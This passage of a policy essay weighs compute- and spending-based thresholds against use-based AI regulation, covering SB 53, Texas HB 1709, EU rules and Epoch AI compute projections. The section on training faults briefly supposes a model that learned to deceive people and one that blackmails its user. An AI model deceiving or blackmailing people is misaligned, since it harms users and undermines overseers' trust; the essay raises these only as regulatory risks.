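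Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the objection. Regulating the largest companies might not be adequate, they say, if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think it would still be necessary, because the newest models would bring new dangers that somebody would have to study. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

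California's legislature similarly conceded in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require new legislation. Under the July draft, if the Attorney General decided that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal promptly, but he could not have extended the law to them himself. The final act instead has the state's Department of Technology review the definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by January 1, 2027.

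The disagreement depends on how long only the companies that spend the most can build models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic supported SB 53's exemptions partly because it considered smaller companies less likely to develop powerful models. If a company with a $100 million budget can match the leaders within a year, a $1 billion threshold gives regulators early information about a danger but little power to contain it. If it takes five years, governments have much more time to prepare. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness, since a company that builds a capable model for less money will probably use less compute too.

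The objection therefore supports a capability test more than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to such triggers because a developer that expects new duties if it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one. Compulsory outside testing could reduce that problem, but the law would then need another way to decide whose models to test.

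### What counts as one company, and as research

The California report also warned that a company-based threshold could cover large businesses in other industries that are merely exploring AI. For example, a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue would cross any plausible revenue threshold. This is a good reason not to use revenue alone, but it isn't an objection to either proposal here. SB 53 would cover the chain only if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the $1 billion trigger would cover it only if it spent that much on frontier research. The report's warning applied to customary company metrics that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and the report also advised against using training compute alone.

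Revenue is also a poor measure of risk, because a developer can train a dangerous model before selling anything. SB 53's revenue test makes more sense as a measure of who can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure that very well either. The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend a definition of a large developer that applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". The hypothetical laboratory, with its $2 billion research budget, fits that description but not the current definition.

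A company might also try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording doesn't mention affiliates, so three subsidiaries that spent $500 million each would all fall below its threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already deal with such tricks. A court can sometimes disregard the legal separation between companies, and banking law has tests for whether one company controls another. They add that an attempt at evasion would be obvious because there are only a few companies at the frontier. A legislature can also deal with the simplest version in advance, as SB 53 does by counting affiliates together.

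Honest arrangements may be harder to classify. Suppose a cloud company owns 30% of a laboratory, has two seats on its board and supplies $800 million of free computing each year. The laboratory spends another $600 million of its own. If the free computing counts as the laboratory's spending, the total is $1.4 billion and the sample trigger covers the laboratory. Otherwise the total is $600 million, well below the threshold. A related question under SB 53 would be whether the cloud company controls the laboratory, and the act doesn't define control.

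A regulator would also have to decide which spending counts as covered research. The sample definition depends on words such as "advanced" and on a comparison with typical human cognition, so a company could argue that a coding model or a robotics project falls outside it. The accounting may be manageable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and describes separating compute costs from staff costs as straightforward. But ordinary tax records might not separate spending on general-purpose models from spending on other AI research.

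*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can game the accounting of a model's cost if the rules exclude repeated computations and abandoned lines of development. A yearly total for the whole company avoids part of this problem, because a failed experiment is research spending even if it contributes nothing to a finished model, but loose rules could still let a company leave out much of its work.

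Whether a company crosses the threshold can also depend on how the law accounts for chips. Suppose a company buys $2.4 billion of chips, uses half of them for covered research and expects them to last four years. If the law counts the full cost when the company pays, the research share is $1.2 billion in the first year, which is enough to cross the threshold. If the law spreads the cost over the life of the chips, the share is $300 million a year, and the chips alone never bring the company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers only to money "spent", so a legislature that adopted it would need to choose an accounting method as well as a dollar figure.

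## The case for regulating uses instead

People who favour regulating uses think that the harm an AI model does depends mostly on what people do with it. The same model might sort film reviews for one company and job applications for another, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. A law about uses also wouldn't have to define frontier research or specify how to count compute.

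### What a model can't know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the argument in March 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, just as an ordinary work email might. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

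A propagandist can similarly ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information needed to make biological weapons was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse biologists' questions too.

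They conclude that most defences belong where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They say experts should still try to misuse new models, but mainly for early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a developer should make its model refuse to produce them. They also think it reasonable for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, although some are innocent, because that inconveniences users much less than refusing all requests to write emails would. By the same reasoning, a developer could block detailed instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, if few legitimate users would miss them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety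 measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or where it is used, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The claim about biological weapons was a judgment about the models of early 2024, and it would be much weaker for a model that could guide a novice through the laboratory work. The argument from context is also mainly about people who misuse a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, no customer had hidden a criminal purpose from the model.

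### Existing law, research and open weights

Existing law already covers some harmful uses of AI. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks American law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. A manufacturer can face a product-liability claim if its AI-controlled machine injures someone. A court can decide any of these cases without finding out how much compute was used to train the model.

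In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare AI models to vehicles. An experienced driver taking a large Ford pickup through a narrow street at 10 mph is less dangerous than a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90 mph, and the same speed limit applies to both. Likewise, a small model used in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a huge one that stays in a research laboratory. They worry that strict compute thresholds would hold back large, low-risk models for climate science or public health.

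The comparison leaves out the rules for carmakers, though. American carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, including those for brakes, and must recall defective ones. These rules apply alongside speed limits for drivers.

A pure use-based rule appeals to start-ups and to developers that publish their weights because training a model creates no duties by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if most defences are outside the model, it may not matter much for safety whether a release is open or closed. They would judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In work with a larger group, they found that this risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual images made without the subject's consent. These findings date from early 2024,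 and a more capable model could change the one about software flaws.

Some opponents of model-level rules don't want new rules about uses either. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* complained that a Texas proposal "penalizes AI use rather than the underlying harmful activity". On this view, the law should punish discrimination and fraud without special rules for AI.

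### A job advertisement in Texas

Giovanni Capriglione proposed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 1709, which the state legislature considered until mid-March 2025. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed bills with the same basic framework.

HB 1709 treated an AI system as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", meaning one that materially affected a person's access to, or terms for, any of 13 listed items, including jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company that used a high-risk system would have to write an impact assessment every year, covering the system's purpose, its data, the risk of unlawful discrimination and the company's plans for monitoring it. Developers and distributors would also have duties under the bill.

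Ball and Ramakrishnan use a job advertisement to show how far this could reach. When an employer advertises a job on social media, the platform's algorithm chooses which users see the post. People who never see it are unlikely to apply, so the algorithm arguably decides who has access to an employment opportunity. The employer might therefore need an impact assessment just to advertise the job.

Their employer is a small business, which the bill as filed would have exempted, but the same question arises for a retailer with 5,000 employees. The answer depends on which decision counts. Under the bill, a substantial factor had to weigh more heavily than any other. The algorithm is a substantial factor if the decision is who sees the advertisement, but probably not if the decision is whom the retailer hires, because interviews and references would matter more. A court would also have to decide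 whether the retailer "deployed" an algorithm that the platform runs. It might also have to decide whether the bill protected job-seekers, since its definition of a consumer left out people acting in an employment context.

The bill instructed courts to interpret it broadly, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading. A cautious retailer would have written the assessment, but one willing to take more risk could have waited. The attorney general had to give a company 30 days' notice and could not sue if it fixed the violation and documented the fix in that time. Otherwise, the company faced a fine of $50,000 to $100,000 per violation.

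HB 1709 also shows that a rule about uses may still need to define when a model has changed. The bill required companies to redo the assessment within 90 days of a "substantial modification". Ball wrote on his blog that frontier language models undergo such modifications "almost monthly" (Fortune, 2025). He was probably exaggerating, because the bill counted only deliberate changes that increased the risk of discrimination. But a company renting a model would have to ask the developer about each update to find out whether it counted.

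The bill exempted the developer of an open-source system only if the developer had taken reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the system for high-risk decisions without substantially modifying it. The developer of a general-purpose model probably could not meet this condition, since anyone can paste a job application into the model and ask for a score.

Texas enacted a much narrower law in June 2025. According to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), it dropped the impact assessments for employers and instead banned specific harmful uses, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. Under the law, unequal results alone can't prove an intent to discriminate, so showing that a hiring tool rejected women twice as often as men would not be enough. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk uses in 2024 but replaced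 it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Faults from training and uses nobody listed

Some dangers are beyond the user's control. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, a hospital that rents it will probably not notice and could not fix it. The user may also be the victim. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that blackmails the person using it. A rule about that person's conduct would make little sense in such a case.

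Frazier and Reddie argue for regulating by context, but they give this objection some support because their proposal depends on information that only the developer has. A model trained mostly on English-language medical texts from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic, and they say fine-tuning can't fully correct what it learned at the start. They want developers to disclose information about their training data so that an industry body or a federal agency can rate which uses a model suits, much as video games are rated by age. They would even accept compute thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny of the data.

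A legislature that regulates uses also has to think of them beforehand. Neither HB 1709's 13 kinds of decision nor its separate list of prohibited uses included designing a pathogen or breaking into another company's computers. Ordinary criminal law already covers hacking, but it usually applies only after someone has done it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that rules about uses affect far more people than rules about frontier developers do. If a company had to complete an assessment for every consequential use, it might let only senior managers decide where to adopt AI. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general-purpose technologies spread better when many people can experiment. This is a strong objection to paperwork like HB 1709's, but a weak one to applying existing fraud law to people who commit fraud with AI, since they already have to obey that law.

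### Many defendants, each within reach

Suppose 3,000 large Texas employers use the same tool to screen job applications, and the tool unfairly rejects older applicants. Under HB 1709, each employer would have had to assess the tool every year. If an official needed four hours to check each assessment, checking all of them for this one tool would take 12,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a federal regulator of frontier developers would have five to ten American companies to supervise.

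Texas would have checked very few of the assessments. Companies would have had to keep them but not file them, and the attorney general could have demanded one only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that companies would write these reports "mostly to themselves" and then put them in a drawer.

Each employer would at least be easy to find. A rejected applicant knows where she applied, and the employer has an office and a bank account in Texas. That would hold even if the tool ran on an open-weight model from a foreign developer with no American assets. A rule about uses works best in cases like this, because it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation or on control over copies of the weights.

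| Step | Rule about models | Rule about uses |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the law covers | Calculate training compute, largely from the developer's records | Decide whether a use is on the list or breaks a general law |
| Find who answers | A few developers, unless others have modified the model | Many companies, usually known to the people affected |
| Check conduct | Test the model and inspect the developer's documents | Examine decisions and records at each company |
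| Compel a remedy | One order can fix the model for every customer, if the developer controls the copies | Each order changes one company's practice, whichever model it runs |

Criminals are harder to find than employers. A phisher already breaks the law and hides his identity, so another rule about his conduct adds little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. A host can recognise a criminal much more easily from hundreds of requests by one account than by judging each request alone. But someone who runs downloaded weights on his own computer has no outside host to report him.

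A use-based law also leaves nobody in charge of checking a new model before it does harm. HB 1709 barred civil penalties over systems that a company had not yet released to customers. That protected research, but a developer could have trained a model with dangerous abilities and no official would have been responsible for testing it. Companies had to assess a high-risk system before using it, but only for the risks of discrimination and the listed prohibited uses.

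Narayanan and Kapoor do want models to be tested, and they want outsiders to lead the testing. A developer would rather not find out that its model is useful for hacking, because it may have no way to prevent that use. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them in, and a law that applies only to uses would not require this. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view makes responsibility for misuse "extremely messy". They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs, but see no legal tool that would make them.

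### Dividing the work between Washington and the states

Congress is considering a split in which the federal government would regulate how developers build models and the states would regulate how people use them. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes a discussion draft, released by Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026, that would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated deployment and use. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act would place narrower limits on state law and would also preserve state rules for companies and people who use AI.

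The boundary between regulating development and regulating deployment is sometimes unclear. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named two California laws that the June draft would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which clearly regulates development. The other concerns watermarks in AI-generated content. A developer may have to build the watermark into its product, but the watermark is meant to inform people who see the content later, so the law could also count as a rule about deployment.

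At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argued that states should handle fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies operating nationwide need consistent rules and that states might define AI products differently. If states keep control over uses, a bank with customers in 30 states could have to assess the same loan system under 30 different laws.

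## Whether training compute still picks out the right models

A compute threshold can cover models that pose no unusual danger and miss others that do. Epoch AI, a non-profit that estimates how much compute developers use, keeps a list of models that includes likely examples of both errors. By mid-2025 it contained 33 models at or above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One was Inflection-2, a 2023 model that Epoch counts among the weaker ones trained with that much compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite as a small but capable model, was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

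These totals are estimates, because developers of closed models rarely publish the figures. Where Epoch knows the number of parameters and training tokens, it calculates the total. Otherwise it often works backwards from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not be confident.

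### How many models the law will cover

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how fast the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, will grow. The researchers first estimated the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, computing speed per dollar of chips, and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, with some adjustment for how many developers stay close to the leader, and counted the models above each threshold.

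| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment stalls | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The counts include only "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users. They also treat all versions built on one large training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, count as one. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

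Recent data can't confirm or refute these projections. Epoch's mid-2025 list had only two models above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known. But Epoch also says that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 6 × 10^27 by then, twelve times Grok 4's total. Growth may have slowed, but secrecy probably explains some of the gap. Outsiders have no comparable published estimates for 2026's closed frontier models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so they can't tell whether the law covers ten models or 40.

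The EU threshold has become easier to reach. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site could complete that many runs in a month. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold, so the same site could produce roughly 40 models at the threshold every month. No developer would use a data centre this way, but in 2023 a run of that size was a major project for a leading company.

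Whether 235 covered models would be too many depends on the purpose of the threshold. If it is meant to identify the frontier, 235 is too many, because Epoch expects an average notable model to use 10^26 FLOP by 2030. But better methods will probably make an average model in 2030 more capable than the best model of 2025. If the 2025 model deserved testing for its ability to help with weapons, the 2030 model does too, and the regulator's problem is finding enough staff to do the testing. In the median scenario, about 155 models cross the threshold between 2028 and 2030, or three every two weeks. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply once per company, so the workload also depends on the number of developers, which Epoch did not forecast.

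### Less training for the same ability

The threshold misses more models as training methods improve. Suppose that in 2023 a certain level of ability would have taken 10^26 FLOP to reach. (Nobody had attempted a run that large. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first on Epoch's list.) If methods become g times as efficient every year, then after t years

compute needed = 10^26 / g^t

With a threefold gain each year, the developer needs only 1/27 of the original compute after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. Epoch cites estimates of the yearly gain from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and the table also includes a sixfold rate.

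| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

At the slowest rate, the EU threshold would still cover the 2026 model, but at 5.3-fold it would be about 15 times too high. Progress may also be uneven, because a single new technique can match a year or more of ordinary improvement.

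Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have reduced the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. It estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, though this is a rough estimate from limited data and the saving varies between benchmarks. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million.

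OpenAI apparently used this saving in 2025. Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch inferred this from spending and timing, since OpenAI had not disclosed the totals. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more time, data and experiments.

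It isn't clear whether either model crossed the American threshold. Epoch estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But according to the later article, training GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4, which suggests a total well above 10^26 FLOP. It does seem clear that the threshold didn't track the best models of that period. According to Epoch, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which would be less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used several times as much but, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, "wasn't assessed to be markedly better" than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

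Epoch expected this mismatch to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon make up a large share of the total, and developers could then improve their models only by using much more compute overall. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. If that was right, newer leading models may be above the American threshold again, but smaller developers can still build models like those of 2025 with the methods that need less compute.

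Distillation weakens the link further, because a model trained on another model's outputs benefits from the compute used to train that other model. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give American developers a lead of about 13 months over Chinese ones, but that distillation cuts this lead by about half. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, distillation has the same effect as a fourfold increase in the Chinese developers' compute. The estimate is reported second-hand and depends on many assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

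### Compute spent on answers

A model can also use more computation when it answers a question, which is called inference. It may write a long chain of reasoning before replying, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. None of this adds to its training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites studies from 2021 and 2023 in which ten times as much inference often helped as much as multiplying pre-training compute by between three and ten. He turns this into a rule of thumb:

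effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, which is four orders of magnitude more, the exponent of its equivalent training compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its actual training compute would be below the EU threshold, even though it would perform like a model above the American one.

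Ord warns against relying too much on this formula. Extra inference helps most on problems where someone can check the answer, such as programming and some mathematics, and on tasks that take people a long time. Many methods of using extra inference also stop helping after a certain point, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. That point was rising quickly, though, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much inference as o1-mini.

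The cost of the extra computation limits the danger to some extent, because users must pay it every time they use the model this way, while a better-trained model gives everyone the benefit at no extra charge. A developer with enough chips to run a million copies of a model can run only 10,000 if each copy needs 100 times as much computation. But a criminal group looking for one serious software flaw may need to pay for only one such answer.

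*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none attached a duty to inference. The definition in California's SB 53 doesn't mention inference either. Adding inference to the training total would not work well. For the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, producing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11. A very long answer of 10 million tokens therefore takes 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the 3.6 × 10^25 used in training, so it would barely change the total even if it solved a problem that no ordinary answer could.

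Counting the computation used to answer every customer would create the opposite problem. If the model produced a billion answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, it would use 8 × 10^23 operations a day. Its total would pass the American threshold after 80 days, even though the model had not changed. Ord similarly objects that training thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use them.

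Another option he suggests is to keep the 10^26 FLOP threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to make good use of long reasoning. The test would still be applied to the model itself. But almost every serious developer now does such post-training, so in practice this might mean lowering the threshold a hundredfold.

### What goes into the total

A threshold that counts only training compute still needs rules about which computation counts as training. The table compares the EU's rules with SB 53. The EU column follows a recital in the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines, which count computation used for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities. SB 53 counts the original training run and, like the Illinois act, the developer's later modifications.

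| Computation | EU rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Failed runs and experiments | Probably not, unless they add to the finished model's capabilities | Not mentioned |
| The developer's further training after release | Yes, added to the same model's total | Yes |
| Answering customers' questions | No | No |

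**Reinforcement learning.** Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the usual formula of 6 operations per parameter per token doesn't fit it well. The model first has to generate answers, at 2 operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard most of them. Suppose the hypothetical model generates 10 trillion tokens of answers and is trained on the best trillion. Generating all the answers takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the training step takes 2.4 × 10^24, so a developer that counted only the training step would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute. The EU's wording seems to include generating the answers, and SB 53's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably does too.

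**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that another model generated. For example, a teacher model with 2 trillion parameters that took 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train might generate 5 trillion tokens for a student model with 100 billion parameters. The student would then train on 10 trillion tokens in all.

| What counts | Student's total | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | None |
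| Also writing the synthetic data | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | EU |
| Also the teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP | EU and American |

The EU's approach corresponds to the middle row, since the recital names synthetic data generation. SB 53's wording could support either of the first two rows. Epoch asks whether the teacher's training should count too, and there are reasonable arguments both ways. The student's abilities partly come from that training. But one teacher might generate data for 50 students, and counting all of its training compute toward each would make 50 small models look like frontier models. Enforcing such a rule would also require knowing the history of every data set, including data the developer bought or found online.

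Before a large training run, developers test many recipes on smaller models. Using media reports, Epoch found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to these experiments, and the rest went to final training runs and answering customers' questions. Epoch thinks that counting experiments would probably reverse the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, with GPT-5 taking more compute, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

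The case for not counting experiments is that they don't change the finished model's weights. Two companies could train identical models, one after 20 failed attempts and the other after none, and the models would be equally dangerous. An experiment that helped several models would also be hard to assign to any one of them. The case for counting experiments is that they teach a developer how to get a more capable model from the same amount of compute in the final run, so counting only the final run understates the effort behind the model.

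**Learning after deployment.** If a developer keeps updating a model's weights from its conversations with users, both laws count that computation toward its training compute. A chatbot can also appear to learn by saving notes and reading them later, without changing any weights. The notes can make it much better at a long task without adding to its training compute.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest repair is to change the compute threshold, but one of the two errors calls for raising it and the other for lowering it. Raising it tenfold might not reduce the workload for long. In Epoch's median projection, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030.

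A legislature could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the workload fairly steady. Epoch's median scenario has 11 notable models a year in that group in 2030, although its other two scenarios have 3 and 56.

But a relative threshold depends on someone knowing the size of the largest run, and a single wasteful run would raise the threshold for everyone. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is high enough to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch puts at 3.4 × 10^25. Models would also fall below the threshold while they were still dangerous. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, a record-setting model would fall below it after about 17 months. Epoch has found that open models that can run on a personal computer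 usually match frontier abilities in less than a year. The law could therefore stop covering the original model just after its abilities had become widely available.

Another approach is to measure effective compute, which is how much compute the same model would have taken with the methods of some fixed year. The hypothetical model used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it came out in 2026 and methods had improved threefold a year since 2023, its effective compute in 2023 terms would be about 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's range for yearly improvement, 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, would put it anywhere from 2.1 × 10^26 to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. This whole range is above the American threshold, but a smaller model's range could easily straddle it. Developers also differ in how good their methods are, and they keep the details secret.

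OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing developers by a more direct measure, log-perplexity, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is essentially the pre-training loss measured on text the model hasn't seen, so lower is better. Unlike a compute total, it improves when a developer finds a better method. Developers can also measure it during training. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began to produce "groundbreaking results" in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

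OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from post-training, which log-perplexity doesn't measure. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which is consistent with Epoch's forecast.

Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and the two scores are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and the same way of dividing text. A regulator would need its own secret test text and a measure that didn't depend on tokens, such as the error per byte. Log-perplexity could then replace compute as a measure of pre-training, but the regulator would still need another measure for post-training.

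### Testing for capabilities

A law could avoid all these conversions by covering models based on what they can do. The US federal government has started to do this. *The AI Landscape*, from the newsletter aicentral (2026), reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to develop classified benchmarks for designating "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Such a test could cover a small model with strong hacking skills and exclude a huge but mediocre one.

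The early results were less orderly. Later that month the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of its cyber abilities. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim supported the government's decision to act but complained that it had no "defined standards or benchmarks" for deciding when a model was safe to release. The newsletter's account differs somewhat. It says that crossing a cybersecurity benchmark threshold triggered the review, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below that threshold. Either way, a developer could not have calculated in advance whether the government would intervene. Classified benchmarks will make intervention even harder to predict, although secrecy also makes it harder to train a model to do badly on the test.

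Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, that capability triggers reward developers for not looking for those capabilities, applies most strongly when developers test their own models. A developer can avoid the trigger without lying, by running fewer tests or choosing ones its model will pass. Government testing removes much of this incentive, but only for models the government knows about and can access.

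The EU's rules have a similar weakness, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP only after somebody notices it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that officials probably relied on having only a few leading companies to watch. He expects their informal knowledge of the industry to be inadequate if cheaper methods let many more companies build comparable models. The compute threshold would then matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it would be the only clear test.

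The best fix is probably to use training compute to select models for scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler propose, and have outsiders test them. A developer could not then avoid the heavier duties by declining to test its own model, because its training compute would already have triggered the outside test. Ansari similarly accepts compute thresholds as a "pre-screen" but not as a complete system of regulation.

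A threshold that triggered only testing could be much lower than one that triggered every duty, but each reduction brings in many more models. On Epoch's figures, a requirement to test every model above 10^25 FLOP would have applied to between 33 and 55 models by mid-2025, while a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have brought in at least 324. If efficiency improves at close to the faster rates, some models that deserve testing will soon be trained with compute closer to 10^23 FLOP, and a regulator would need quick, cheap tests to sort through the many models above that lower threshold.

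## When a modified model becomes a new model, and whose it is

An official who enforces a compute threshold has to know when a modified model counts as a new one. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model publishes its weights in January. By June the developer has released two updates, and a hospital has fine-tuned a copy on its own records. A hobbyist has compressed another copy from 800 gigabytes to 200 by storing each weight with fewer bits, and a start-up has merged two fine-tuned copies by averaging their weights. At least six different sets of weights are now in use.

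If every change produced a new model, the hospital would have to give the EU the same paperwork as the company that spent $45 million on training. But some changes have to count, or a company could retrain the model almost completely and leave the original developer responsible for the result. The EU AI Act's recitals say that modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission set a rule for this in its July 2025 guidelines.

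### The developer's own changes

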